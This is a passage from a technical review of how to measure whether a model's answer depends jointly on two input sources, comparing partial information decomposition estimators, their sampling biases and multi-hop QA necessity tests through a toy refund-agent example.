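The negative values in the single-source columns are correct. Three quarters of all requests succeed, but only half of those for 60-day-old orders do. A customer in the second row got a refund even though the order's age made one less likely, so the age was misleading evidence about that verdict.

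The interactions are a poor guide to which verdicts needed both facts. Only a refusal needs both, and its interaction is zero. The highest scores are in the second and third rows, where one fact guarantees the refund and the other points toward a refusal. The interaction is positive because the first fact corrects the misleading one, as happened with the unrelated premises in the student essays. The average over the four cases describes the shop's rule reasonably well, but it hides how little the separate scores show about whether a verdict needed both facts.

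Williams and Beer avoid negative values by averaging over all cases with the same outcome. The age of the order then gives 1 bit about refusals and 0.08 bits about approvals. However, these averages no longer describe one customer, and the average for approvals hides the misleading evidence in the second row.

Yang, Wang and Hu (2025), in *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level*, split the information in each case into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Their estimator, LSMI, starts by writing pointwise information as the difference between two *surprises*:

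i(x;y) = [−log p(x)] − [−log p(x|y)].

LSMI uses two measures of surprise for each source: how unusual its value is overall, and how unusual it is among cases with the same answer. Neither can be negative when the source has a discrete set of values. To get redundancy, LSMI takes the smaller of the two sources' overall surprises and subtracts the smaller of their surprises given the answer. The other terms follow from the usual equations.

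In the second row of the table, each fact has an overall surprise of 1 bit. Among approvals, a third of the orders are 60 days old and two thirds have a 90-day window, so the surprises there are 1.585 and 0.585 bits. Redundancy is 1 − 0.585 = 0.415 bits. The unique information is then 0 bits for the window and −1 bit for the age, and synergy is +1 bit. The method can therefore still produce negative parts, and the synergy still includes the correction of misleading evidence.

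For images, sound and text, LSMI trains one neural network per source to estimate how unusual each example is, along with classifiers that predict the answer from each source alone and from both together. Yang and colleagues compared LSMI with BATCH, the estimator that Xiu and colleagues used for vision-language models. On six datasets, LSMI took 426 to 679 seconds, while BATCH took about 1,700 to 59,680 seconds. BATCH took longest on datasets with many classes.

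LSMI also gave accurate estimates for simple rules with a little noise added. For XOR, it estimated 0.691 of the 0.693 nats of synergy (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For OR, which is AND with the labels reversed, it estimated 0.215 nats of redundancy and 0.345 of synergy, compared with reference values of 0.215 and 0.347 (0.311 and 0.5 bits).

The OR result is puzzling because the reference values match Bertschinger's measure rather than LSMI's own definition. Without noise, that definition gives an average of 0.561 bits of redundancy, 0.75 bits of synergy and −0.25 bits unique to each source. Noise can explain the difference because it adds its own surprise to each source, which can change which source is less surprising. With enough noise, the average redundancy falls to 0.311 bits, but the result then depends on details of the sources that have nothing to do with the answer.

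If one source is nearly always less surprising than the other, LSMI counts all of that source's information as redundant and none as unique. This could affect results on real data. On the four datasets that Yang and colleagues compared with human ratings, LSMI assigned the second source at most 0.01 nats of unique information, but people rated its unique contribution between 1.45 and 2.87 out of 5 on three of them. BATCH also produced mostly low figures, so LSMI's definition may not be the only reason.

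LSMI did better in other comparisons. On a dataset of food photographs with text, its estimates correlated with human ratings at 0.98 for redundancy and 0.95 for information unique to the text. In videos of everyday actions, redundancy was highest for musical instruments, which people can recognise by sight or sound, and synergy was highest for actions such as ripping paper and tickling. These results suggest that LSMI can sort examples into plausible groups, but they don't show that its synergy for a single example measures how much that answer needed both sources.

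### Probability, log probability and log odds

The refusal in the shop had an interaction of zero because the calculation used logarithms. The probability of refusal was 0.25 with neither fact, 0.5 with either one alone and 1 with both. Each fact doubled the probability, so their effects on its logarithm added exactly. Measured in probability, the interaction is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = +0.25.

A change of scale can also reverse the score's sign. Suppose an agent approves a refund with probability 0.1 when given neither source, 0.3 when given either one alone, and 0.6 when given both.

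| Scale | No interaction means that each source | Predicted probability with both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Adds a fixed amount | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Log probability | Multiplies the probability by a fixed factor | 0.90 | −0.41 |
| Log odds | Multiplies the odds by a fixed factor | 0.62 | −0.10 |

The last two interactions use natural logarithms. All three calculations are correct, but each compares the agent's behavior with a different baseline for what it would do if the sources didn't interact.

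A score measured in probability suits questions about consequences. Among 1,000 requests, the agent would approve 100 with neither source and 600 with both. The sources' separate gains account for 400 of the extra 500 approvals, and the other 100 occur only because the agent has both. Those 100 approvals should matter to a manager who pays for the refunds.

The log scale suits questions about information. The policy triples the probability of approval on its own but only doubles it when the agent already has the order record, so it is less informative about this answer with the record than without it. Anyone who measures joint dependence in bits is using this scale. For example, Zheng and colleagues define the pointwise information from retrieved passages as the increase in the log probability of the known answer.

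Log odds are a suitable scale for testing whether an agent giving a yes-or-no verdict does more than accumulate evidence. If two pieces of evidence are independent given the true verdict, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a fixed factor for each, which adds a fixed amount to the log odds. An agent that followed this rule would approve with probability 0.62 when it had both sources, an interaction of +0.12 on the probability scale. The actual interaction of +0.10 is therefore no sign that the agent did more than accumulate evidence.

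The length of the answer limits which scale testers can use. If each token of a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the exact answer has a probability of about 0.00003, and any interaction measured in probability will be tiny. Testers have to use logarithms or group answers by meaning. Log odds and log probability are almost the same when probabilities are this low, so the surrogate that Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit to log odds effectively uses the log-probability scale for long answers.

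Logarithms can also exaggerate rare outcomes. Suppose an agent gives an answer with a probability of one in a million when it has at most one of two sources, and one in a thousand when it has both. The log interaction is 6.9, a large score even though the agent almost never gives the answer with both sources.

Mages and Rohner show that a decomposition can still hold after a change of scale if the rule for adding its parts changes too, just as adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities. They recommend that Shapley values use the form of addition that fits the measure. This keeps the calculation consistent, but the tester still has to decide which form of addition describes sources that don't interact.

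In some cases, the sign of the interaction is the same on every scale that preserves the order of the probabilities. If one source has no effect alone but improves the result when the other is present, the interaction is positive. If each source alone does as well as both together, and better than having no source, the interaction is negative. The choice of scale can change the sign when each source helps alone and the two together do better still, which is probably common in practice.

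The original refund table, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.95, belongs to this last group. Its interaction is positive on all three scales: 0.30 in probability, 0.36 in log probability and 2.34 in log odds. Readers can check this if the tester publishes the four probabilities.

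## Estimating joint distributions from limited samples

In the shop examples, every probability was known. A real tester has to estimate the probabilities from a few hundred or a few thousand cases. The joint information is the hardest part to estimate, because the same cases have to cover far more combinations of values. The estimate is usually too high, and the excess looks just like synergy.

### Information from coin tosses

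Suppose the policy and the order record each take one of ten equally likely values, independently of each other. The agent ignores both and tosses a fair coin to decide each refund, so the two inputs give no information about the verdict, either separately or together. A tester with 500 cases counts how often each verdict occurs with each value and calculates the mutual information from these frequencies, which gives the *plug-in* estimate.

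Each policy value occurs about 50 times, so its verdicts split almost evenly. But there are 100 combinations of policy and record, with about five cases each, and five verdicts can't split evenly. Most combinations therefore seem to favour one verdict, and the plug-in estimate counts this as information. When the variables are independent, the average error is roughly

bias ≈ (a − 1)(m − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits,

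where a is the number of values the source can take, m is the number of possible answers and N is the number of cases. For one source this is 9/693, or 0.013 bits. For the pair, a is 100 and the bias is 99/693, or 0.143 bits. The whole-minus-sum score is then about 0.12 bits, although there is no synergy at all.

The formula is a first-order approximation and is inaccurate with only five cases per combination. A fuller calculation gives a slightly higher false score, or a much higher one if each source has 100 values.

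| Values per source | Calculation | Each source alone | Both sources | Whole-minus-sum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | First-order formula | 0.013 | 0.143 | 0.117 |
| 10 | Fuller calculation | 0.013 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 100 | Fuller calculation | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.63 |

With 100 values per source there are 10,000 combinations, so nearly every case has its own combination. A combination that occurs once has only one verdict, so the sources seem to determine the verdict. The joint estimate is therefore close to its ceiling of 1 bit even though the true value is zero. Subtracting the bias given by the first-order formula can't correct the estimate, because the formula gives 14 bits, which is impossible for an estimate that can't exceed 1 bit.

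For two sources with k values each, the first-order bias of the whole-minus-sum score is (k − 1)²(m − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits, where m is the number of possible answers and N is the number of cases. With a yes-or-no answer, the tester needs about 5,800 cases to keep this bias below 0.01 bits if k is 10, and about 707,000 if k is 100.

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they record several neurons at once. In *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) found that limited samples inflate synergy much more than redundancy. They mainly used Bertschinger's measure, but confirmed the result with MMI and with Williams and Beer's measure. In the coin-toss shop, limited samples would add, to first order, about 0.13 bits of false synergy and 0.013 bits of false redundancy under MMI.

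The bias also creates more false synergy when the sources are less informative. Averaging over many tasks reduces random error but not this bias. Lorenz and colleagues developed corrections that removed large biases from synergy estimates based on brain recordings of several species. It is an open question whether these corrections work equally well on clustered text.

The same bias may partly explain why Halder and colleagues' estimate of one reasoning step's synergy rose as they increased the number of clusters.

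### Sorting the sources into fewer categories

The obvious remedy is to use fewer categories. CVX, the first of two estimators that Liang and colleagues built for Bertschinger's measure, sorts each source into bins or clusters and counts how often each combination occurs. It then searches for the coupling of the sources with the least joint information, as that measure requires. This problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a false minimum. CVX can handle about 100 values for each source and for the target.

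CVX is exact only for its input table. If one cluster contains both parcels that arrived 12 days ago and parcels that arrived 40 days ago, the clustered record no longer shows whether a parcel is within a 30-day refund window, and the estimate misses real synergy. Finer clusters preserve the difference but bring back the false synergy. These errors have opposite signs and can cancel, so a plausible result isn't evidence that the number of clusters was right.

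Liang and colleagues showed that CVX recovers the known values for AND, OR and XOR. They also applied it to a mixture of two Gaussians, with a million samples and 50 bins per source. This gives an average of 400 samples per combination of bins, and the first-order bias of the joint information is only 0.002 bits. Neither test shows how the method performs with a few hundred samples.

### BATCH replaces the table with a network

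BATCH, the second estimator, is for sources with too many values to tabulate. It works on one batch of cases at a time:

1. Two neural networks turn the sources into vectors. For each possible answer, BATCH scores every pairing of a first source from one case with a second source from another. These scores form a candidate coupling.
2. The *Sinkhorn step* rescales the rows and columns of scores in turn until each source predicts the answer as well as it does in the data. Separate classifiers, each trained on one source, supply the predictions to match.
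3. BATCH calculates the redundancy under this coupling and adjusts the networks to increase it, which is equivalent to lowering the joint information. It then moves on to another batch.

If the search for the minimum joint information stops too early, it overestimates that minimum and therefore underestimates synergy. If the single-source classifiers are weaker than the predictor that sees both sources, the information they miss appears to require both sources, and the synergy estimate is too high.

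Liang and colleagues tested both estimators on labels generated from 50-dimensional hidden variables. Some variables were unique to one source and others were common to both, so the team knew which kinds of information each label depended on. They inferred the total information from the best model's accuracy, so the reference values are approximate. The table gives values in bits for three of the ten datasets.

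| Label depends on | Term | Reference | CVX | BATCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources in combination | Synergy | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Only what the sources share | Redundancy | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| A mixture | Redundancy | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| The same mixture | Synergy | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Both estimators identified the largest term when the label depended on only one kind of information, but they found only about a quarter of the synergy. In the mixture, synergy should have been twice the redundancy, but BATCH estimated it to be slightly lower. CVX reported 0.05 bits of synergy for all five datasets that had none, while BATCH reported no synergy on them. Liang and colleagues attribute such nonzero readings to random noise in the labels, but sampling bias or information lost in clustering could also have caused them.

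These errors are a reason to treat BATCH's results, including those from the study of 26 vision-language models, as rough comparisons rather than exact amounts.

### Gaussian formulas

Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023) point out in *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* that Liang and colleagues did not examine the bias of their estimates. The method Venkatesh and colleagues propose assumes that the sources and the target are jointly Gaussian, so the covariance matrix determines all the information. The size of this matrix grows only with the square of the number of dimensions. The method searches for the covariance between the sources that gives the least joint information.

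Venkatesh and colleagues' method is restricted to Gaussian couplings, so the true minimum may be lower and its synergy estimate is a lower bound. They conjecture that the bound is exact when the data are Gaussian. To test the method in high dimensions, they combined small independent systems whose PID terms were known and should add up. The method recovered the totals, but MMI did not. They also proposed and tested a correction for sampling bias, which they believe was the first for PID.

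For independent Gaussian variables, Gaussian estimates of the whole-minus-sum score have no first-order bias. The first-order bias of each mutual information estimate is the number of source dimensions times the number of target dimensions, divided by 2N ln 2. Combining two sources adds their dimensions, so the joint bias equals the sum of the single-source biases and cancels in the score. Discrete estimates lack this advantage because combining sources multiplies their numbers of values. The separate Gaussian terms are still biased: with five dimensions for each source and the target and 50 samples, MMI would give roughly 0.36 bits each of false redundancy and false synergy.

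The Gaussian assumption is also a poor fit for many questions about text. A covariance matrix records only linear relations between pairs of variables. In an XOR of two fair bits, every pair of variables is independent, so all the covariances are zero and a Gaussian formula gives zero information instead of the correct 1 bit of synergy. Lorenz and colleagues warn that Gaussian estimates on discrete data can show synergy or redundancy that clearly isn't there.

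Embeddings add a further difficulty because they have many dimensions. Two sources with 768 dimensions each have nearly 1.2 million distinct variances and covariances together. A tester with 500 cases would have to compress the embeddings before estimating their joint distribution, and the compression could discard whatever the answer depended on.

*Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, May 2026) extends the Gaussian approach to any number of sources, with formulas that need no search. The method uses a hypothetical copy of each source that keeps that source's relation to the target but is independent of the other copies once the target is known. Total synergy is the information from the real sources minus the information from the copies. To isolate synergy that needs exactly three sources, the method compares copies of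 all the pairs with copies of all the triples.

Calculating the total takes little computation even with many sources, but breaking it down by group size takes a lot. With 18 one-dimensional sources, one of the matrices would have 437,580 rows. Lyu and colleagues checked the breakdown on a benchmark with five Gaussian sources. When a covariance matrix is nearly singular, they add a small constant to its diagonal, which keeps the result finite but doesn't make up for missing data.

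Their synergy is a different quantity from Bertschinger's and can be negative. Suppose two sources are almost identical readings of a target, with noise as large as the signal. Together they give about 0.5 bits. Two readings with independent noise would give 0.79 bits, because some of the noise would cancel. The total synergy is the difference, about −0.29 bits.

In *A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems*, Liardi, Blackburne and colleagues (2025) stay closer to Bertschinger's definition. They search for the least joint information that preserves the relation between every source and every part of the target. For Gaussian variables, this is a convex problem that can be solved even for large systems, but as with Venkatesh and colleagues' method, the result is generally a lower bound on the higher-order information. They designed the method for systems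 that change over time and tested it on simulations and brain recordings, so its value for measuring answers to questions is unknown.

### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour methods need neither bins nor a Gaussian assumption. *Partial information decomposition for mixed discrete and continuous random variables* (Barà, Antonacci and colleagues, 2024) presents one for a discrete target and continuous sources, which suits a verdict that depends on numerical measurements. For each case, the method finds the distance to the fifth-nearest case with the same answer, then counts all cases within that distance, whatever their answer. If most of them have the same answer as the original case, the sources are informative at that point. The method reuses these distances for the single-source estimates so that some of the errors cancel. It uses Williams and Beer's measure of redundancy.

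With 300 samples, the estimates followed the true values closely for XOR and AND rules based on the signs of two or three numbers. The bias was most noticeable in the joint information and the synergy, and it increased with more dimensions and fewer samples.

Each source in these tests was a single number. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) reports that traditional estimators often fail once the variables have more than about ten dimensions in total. These estimators are therefore an option for a sensor reading or a price, but not for a raw text embedding.

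### When to trust a neural estimate

A neural estimator trains a network, called a *critic*, to distinguish real pairs of X and Y from mismatched ones. The more information X gives about Y, the easier this is. With enough training, though, the critic can memorise the real pairs, and the estimate keeps rising past the true value.

Abdelaleem and colleagues stop this by checking the critic on separate test data after each round of training. They choose the round with the highest test estimate and report the training estimate from that round. They then repeat the calculation on subsets of the data to see how the result depends on sample size.

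They found that the method works when a few hidden dimensions account for the relation between the variables. In one simulation, X and Y each had 500 dimensions but only ten hidden ones mattered, and 256 samples were enough to recover the true 4 bits. With 100 hidden dimensions, about 100,000 samples recovered only part of the information. With 500 hidden dimensions, even that many samples gave no reliable estimate. The number of samples needed is proportional to the square of the number of hidden dimensions and inversely proportional to the information, so weak dependence is especially hard to measure.

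For pairs of noisy images of handwritten digits that shared only the digit itself, 16,384 samples gave an estimate of 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, close to the true value of about 3.3. For natural images, estimates from a network trained from scratch were still rising at about 100,000 samples, while those based on a pretrained image network soon levelled off. Pretrained embeddings may therefore reduce the data a tester needs, provided they retain the details that affect the answer.

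These estimators measure ordinary mutual information, not synergy. The whole-minus-sum score needs three estimates, one for the pair and one for each source. If each had an independent error of 0.12 bits, the score's error would be about 0.21 bits, which is more than the entire score of 0.189 bits in the shop with two refund windows.

### Reading the probabilities from the model

When the target is the model's own answer, the tester may not have to estimate its distribution from counts. Many models can report the probability of each option. If pᵢ is the model's distribution over answers in case i, and p̄ is the average of these distributions over all N cases, then

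I(X₁,X₂;Y) ≈ H(p̄) − (1/N) Σ H(pᵢ).

In the coin-toss shop, the model would give each verdict a probability of 0.50 in every case. Both terms would be 1 bit, so the estimate would be exactly zero for any number of cases. For other models, the remaining bias is small and makes the estimate slightly too low. It no longer matters that each combination of sources occurs only once.

The single-source terms are harder to estimate. To find what can be learned about the verdict from the policy alone, the tester has to average the model's answers over the order records that could plausibly accompany it. If the sources are independent, the tester can pair every policy with every record, though 50 of each require 2,500 runs. Otherwise, many of these pairs, such as a laptop policy with an order for headphones, would never occur.

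The alternative is to remove the record and read the model's prediction from the policy alone. This takes only one extra run per source and case, but the result depends on how the record is removed. It describes how the model behaves without a record, which may differ from its average behaviour over real records. Bertschinger's synergy still requires a search over couplings.

If the provider hides the probabilities, the tester has to run the model repeatedly on each input and count the answers. With 20 runs per input and a yes-or-no answer near 50–50, the plug-in entropy estimate is about 0.036 bits too low. If the tester uses removal, this error raises the joint information and both single-source terms equally, so the whole-minus-sum score is about 0.036 bits too low, and the error now produces false net redundancy instead of false net synergy.

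Seeing the model's probabilities may not be enough either. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the final answer applies only to that reasoning, and another attempt could lead to a different answer. For an agent that calls tools, the tester also has to deal with the noise from repeated runs discussed earlier.

### Sources never observed together with the answer

Sometimes no dataset contains all the inputs and the output together. A shop may have one archive linking policies to verdicts, another linking order records to verdicts, and a log that pairs policies with order records but omits the verdict. In *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data*, Liang, Ling and colleagues (2023) study what can be inferred about synergy from such data.

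The first two archives are enough to calculate redundancy and unique information under Bertschinger's measure. Synergy also depends on the joint information, which the archives can only limit. The first lower bound is

S ≥ R − I(X₁;X₂) + min I(X₁;X₂|Y),

where the minimum is over every joint distribution that fits all three archives. The second comes from disagreement. If the best predictor from the policy often disagrees with the best predictor from the record, and neither source has much unique information, there must be some synergy.

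To get the upper bound, the tester would ideally consider every distribution that fits all three archives and find the one with the most joint information. Liang and colleagues prove that this is computationally intractable in general, even when the target has only four values. They therefore drop some constraints, which makes the bound easier to calculate but looser.

The shop with two refund windows is the best possible case. It never refuses a refund for a recent order or for a product with a long window, so every refusal must combine an old order with a short window. The three archives therefore determine the full distribution. In the first bound, redundancy is 0.311 bits, and the sources share no information on their own and 0.189 bits once the verdict is known. The lower and upper bounds are both 0.5 bits, so the tester can calculate the synergy exactly without any case that contains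 both sources and the verdict.

XOR is the worst case because every pair of its variables is independent, just as if all three were separate coin tosses. The archives are therefore consistent with both 1 bit of synergy and none, so no valid lower bound can exceed zero. But Liang and colleagues give 1 bit as the first lower bound for XOR, which appears to be an error.

In 100,000 random distributions over three bits, the lower bounds were on average 0.18 bits below the true synergy, and the upper bound was 0.62 bits above it. On real datasets, the range between the bounds was often too wide to be useful. The reference values below come from the full joint data after clustering, so they are estimates too.

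| Dataset | Better lower bound | Reference synergy | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSTARD (sarcasm in videos) | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| UR-FUNNY (humour in talks) | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| MOSEI (sentiment in videos) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| ENRICO (app screens) | 0.01 | 1.02 | 2.09 |
| VQA (questions about images) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.97 |

Liang and colleagues note that the lower bound rises with the reference synergy across the first three datasets and a fourth, MOSI. But only MUSTARD's lower bound is clearly above zero. The midpoint of the bounds is not a reliable estimate, since it is close to the reference value for ENRICO (1.05) but far from it for MOSEI (0.49).

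The reference values can depend heavily on how researchers prepare the data. Elsewhere in the same paper, the synergy for VQA is 4.92, about five times the upper bound in the table, so the two figures must describe different versions of the task.

### Checks that can expose a false score

To find out how much information an estimator reports when there is none, a tester can shuffle the answers among the cases, redo the calculation, and repeat this many times. Barà and colleagues use this kind of test to decide whether each PID term is statistically significant. In the coin-toss shop with ten values per source, the shuffled data would also give a score of about 0.14 bits, so the tester would have no reason to believe the original score.

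Shuffling the answers tests whether the sources give any information, which is a weaker claim than synergy. A stricter control is to shuffle only the order records, and only among cases with the same verdict. Each source keeps its relation to the verdict, but the two sources become independent once the verdict is known. The true whole-minus-sum score of the shuffled data is −I(X₁;X₂), which can't be positive, so any positive score from that data is sampling error. A score from the real data is evidence of net synergy only if it clearly exceeds the scores from this control.

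A subsampling curve shows whether the estimate depends on the number of cases. Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend dividing the data into two equal parts, then three, and so on up to ten, averaging the estimates across the parts each time, and extending the trend to an infinite sample. If the trend isn't roughly a straight line, they advise reporting that the estimate failed. In the coin-toss shop, the joint estimate is about 0.17 bits with all 500 cases and 0.34 bits with half of them. Extending the line to an infinite sample gives almost exactly zero.

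With 100 values per source, however, the same check would mislead the tester. The joint estimate looks stable, at 0.97 bits with 500 cases and 0.98 with 250, because both values are close to the ceiling. Shuffling the answers would reveal the problem, since the estimate would stay at 0.97.

Synthetic data can also reveal when an estimator misses synergy. The tester needs datasets with known synergy and datasets with none, and both should match the real data in sample size and number of dimensions. Succeeding on an XOR of two bits only requires estimating a table with eight cells, so it is little evidence that the estimator will work on 500 pairs of long documents. A better test keeps the real documents and replaces the system's answers with the output of a known rule, such as whether exactly one of the two documents mentions a date.

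Agreement between estimators is useful only if they are likely to fail in different ways. On the synthetic data with 0.56 bits of pure synergy, CVX and BATCH gave 0.14 and 0.15 bits. A tester who didn't know the reference value would probably have taken this agreement as confirmation that the estimates were accurate.

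## How to tell whether a score is right

A score of joint dependence can be right or wrong only about a specific claim. Researchers often treat three different claims as one: that the task requires both sources, that the data contain synergy about the correct answer, and that this model used both sources. For the refund agent, any one of them can be true while the other two are false.

| Situation | Task requires both | Data contain synergy | Model used both |
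|---|---|---|---|
| Every product has a 30-day window, and the agent approves every request | Yes | No | No |
| Windows are 30 or 90 days, but this order is 20 days old, and the agent approves every request | No | Yes | No |
| The order record always states whether a refund is due, but the agent approves one only if it also has the policy | No | No | Yes |

In the top row, nobody can work out the verdict without reading the policy, but the policy provides zero bits of information because its text never changes. In the middle row, the record alone is enough to decide this request, while the 0.5 bits of synergy are measured over the whole population of orders. In the bottom row, the policy adds no information about the correct verdict because the record already determines it, yet this agent won't approve a refund without the policy.

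A score for the model can differ from a label for the task even when both are right, because they describe different things. Annotators who mark the passages a question needs describe the task, while masking and replay describe the model. Information decomposition describes the data if its target is the correct answer, and the model if its target is the model's choice, as in the study of 26 vision-language models.

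### Questions that were supposed to need two passages

The best evidence on whether a score is right comes from *multi-hop* questions, whose writers intended the reader to link facts from several passages. Each link is a hop. In HotpotQA, the model receives ten paragraphs, and the writer based the question on two of them.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that read each paragraph separately, so it couldn't combine information across them. It gave the answer from the paragraph that seemed most likely to contain one. Its F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer, was 67.08. The best system they listed for this setting scored 69.76.

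One question asked for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. One of the ten paragraphs supplied with it linked the reserve to the bonobo, and another gave the bonobo's former name. But only one of the ten was about an animal, so a reader could answer without using the reserve. Graduate students took such shortcuts too. On 200 questions, they scored 87.37 with all ten paragraphs and 82.06 when the researchers withheld one of the two meant to be needed.

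Min and colleagues then sorted 100 questions by hand. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35 had distractors too weak to rule out a guess, 26 contained more detail than a reader needed, and 8 needed a single fact. They excluded the other 4 because their answers were faulty.

A question that can be answered from one paragraph because the prompt describes only one animal would need two paragraphs if the prompt described another. Whether an answer needs two sources therefore depends on the rest of the prompt, and a tester who drops irrelevant passages (distractors) to save computation may change the result. Harder distractors don't guarantee that a question needs both sources. When Min and colleagues chose distractors that misled their model, its score fell to 46.84, but retraining on similar distractors brought it back to 60.10.

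These results show what a model *can* do without linking passages. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, tried to measure how much models actually answer this way. They ran the model twice, each time with one of the two supporting paragraphs removed, and kept the answer it was more confident in. If that answer was correct, the model hadn't needed the paragraphs together. XLNet, a large model at the time, scored 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 of those points required both paragraphs. A much simpler model earned about as many points that required both, so most of XLNet's apparent improvement over it came from answering without linking the paragraphs.

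Trivedi and colleagues' probe compares the full input with the better of two single sources, as synergy under MMI does, so it also counts cases in which each source only adds its own part. The researchers point out that the probe also penalises a model that has already learned one of the facts and links it correctly to the other.

### The same test on models from 2026

In *REALHOP* (September 2026), Tao, Yuan and colleagues published similar measurements for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. For questions that a model answered correctly with the full context, they removed the evidence for one hop at a time and recorded how often the model then failed. They call this share the *behavioral necessity rate*. The table gives averages over the three models, in percent.

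| Benchmark | Necessity rate | Accuracy, full context | Accuracy, background removed | Accuracy, one hop removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

On HotpotQA, the models still answered correctly after about five in six removals of evidence. Removing background text of similar length made almost no difference, so the failures came from losing evidence. Even on Plausible Distractors, a version of HotpotQA with complete but incorrect chains of facts added, the models still answered correctly after about half of the removals.

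A low necessity rate has several possible explanations. Suppose a model answers a two-hop question correctly when either passage is removed on its own. If it fails when both are removed, either passage alone was sufficient and the interaction is −1. If it still succeeds, it needed neither passage and the interaction is 0. Removing one passage at a time can't distinguish these cases. Parametric knowledge probably explains many of them. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models reason, reports that models frequently bypass the intended steps, for example through a direct association between the first and last entities in a chain.

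A high rate is easier to interpret. If removing either passage alone makes the system fail a two-hop question, the interaction for that question is at least 1, whether or not the system answers correctly with both passages removed.

Tao and colleagues obtained high rates by rebuilding the questions with fictional entities and adding a complete path to a wrong answer for each hop. In their example, Evan Hale's son and nephew each wrote a manuscript, and the two manuscripts are in different museums. A model that looks only for a manuscript in a museum can't tell which one the question means. On 790 MuSiQue questions, this raised the necessity rate from 27.4% to 94.4%, while accuracy with the full context remained between 68.5% and 83.5%. Some of the increase may come from the added wrong answers. Once the tester removes a hop from the correct path, a wrong path may be the only complete one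 left, and the model may follow it when it could otherwise have guessed the right answer.

These results weaken every comparison with labels on the original benchmarks, including SPEX's recovery of marked sentences in HotpotQA. If a model answered without using a marked passage, an accurate method should give that passage no credit, but the comparison counts this as an error. Labels can also be wrong about the text. *ConRAG* (2026) reports that 312 of 2,066 MuSiQue questions contain at least one labelled link that no document supports. The check looked for the words of each entity's name, so it may have missed supporting documents that use a different name.

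### Passages that repeat the same fact

When two passages both contain the answer, either one is enough to answer the question, but a model may still do better with both. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, tested this with documents about invented events, which no model could have learned about in training. The documents were written as news, social media, corporate text, encyclopedia articles and blogs. Without any document, the four models answered only 1.7–4.0% of questions correctly.

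Each model then received one to five documents. The extra ones were exact copies of the first, paraphrases of it, or documents about the same fact from other genres. GPT-4o had already answered correctly from each original document alone, so each was sufficient for a strong reader. The first four columns of results below cover the same 1,900 questions. The last covers 551 questions from a larger pool that was slightly easier overall.

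| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five genres | Encyclopedia article alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.532 | 0.525 | 0.567 | 0.772 | 0.701 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.696 | 0.663 | 0.673 | 0.869 | 0.844 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.726 | 0.721 | 0.716 | 0.878 | 0.846 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.689 | 0.682 | 0.677 | 0.801 | 0.824 |

Adding copies and paraphrases raised correctness only slightly, while adding documents from other genres raised it substantially. Ross and colleagues attribute the gain to diversity. To check whether the added documents simply stated the answer more explicitly, they repeated the test with the 8B model on 252 questions whose documents never used the answer's wording. Correctness still rose from 0.417 with one document to 0.647 with five.

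Another possible explanation is that much of the gain comes from including one easy document. Every set of five genres includes an encyclopedia article, and in the last column that article alone did almost as well as the whole set for two models and better than the whole set for Gemma. Comparing the whole set with the best single document for each question would test this.

The gain also doesn't show that the answers needed two documents. With a second genre, the 8B model's correctness rose from 0.726 to 0.808. Ross and colleagues didn't test the second document alone, but if correctness with it were also 0.726, the interaction would be 0.808 − 0.726 − 0.726 + 0.021 = −0.62. The documents would then be mostly redundant for this model, even though adding the second one helps.

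### When a copy changes the attribution

Ross and colleagues cite an earlier finding that duplicating a passage changes what a model attributes its answer to, but not whether the answer is correct. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) gave Qwen-3 8B five passages for each of 200 HotpotQA questions and asked it to list the ones it used. When they added a second copy of one passage, the share of correct answers stayed at 0.585. But the lists changed, and the share of listed passages that matched the labels rose from 0.823 to 0.845.

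This attribution is the model's own report, so the change doesn't show that the answer depended on different text. The change may not be an error either. Suppose the model first lists one labelled passage and one unlabelled passage, and then also lists the copy under the copy's own identifier. The list is still accurate, but the share of listed passages that match the labels rises from a half to two thirds.

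Duplicating a source also changes the measured attributions. Suppose the refund agent needs the policy and the order record, and its search returns the policy twice. Deleting only one copy has no effect, so a method that removes one source at a time gives both copies zero. Before the duplication, the policy and the record each had a Shapley value of ½. Afterwards, each copy has ⅙ and the record has ⅔, so the policy's total falls from ½ to ⅓.

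This is defensible if the scores divide a payment. It is an error if they are meant to measure how much the verdict depends on the policy's content, because the agent still can't decide without that content. The Shapley interaction index also falls, from 1 between the record and the original policy to ½ between the record and each copy. A tester can avoid this by merging identical passages into one source before scoring. Paraphrases are harder because the tester has to decide whether they count as the same source.

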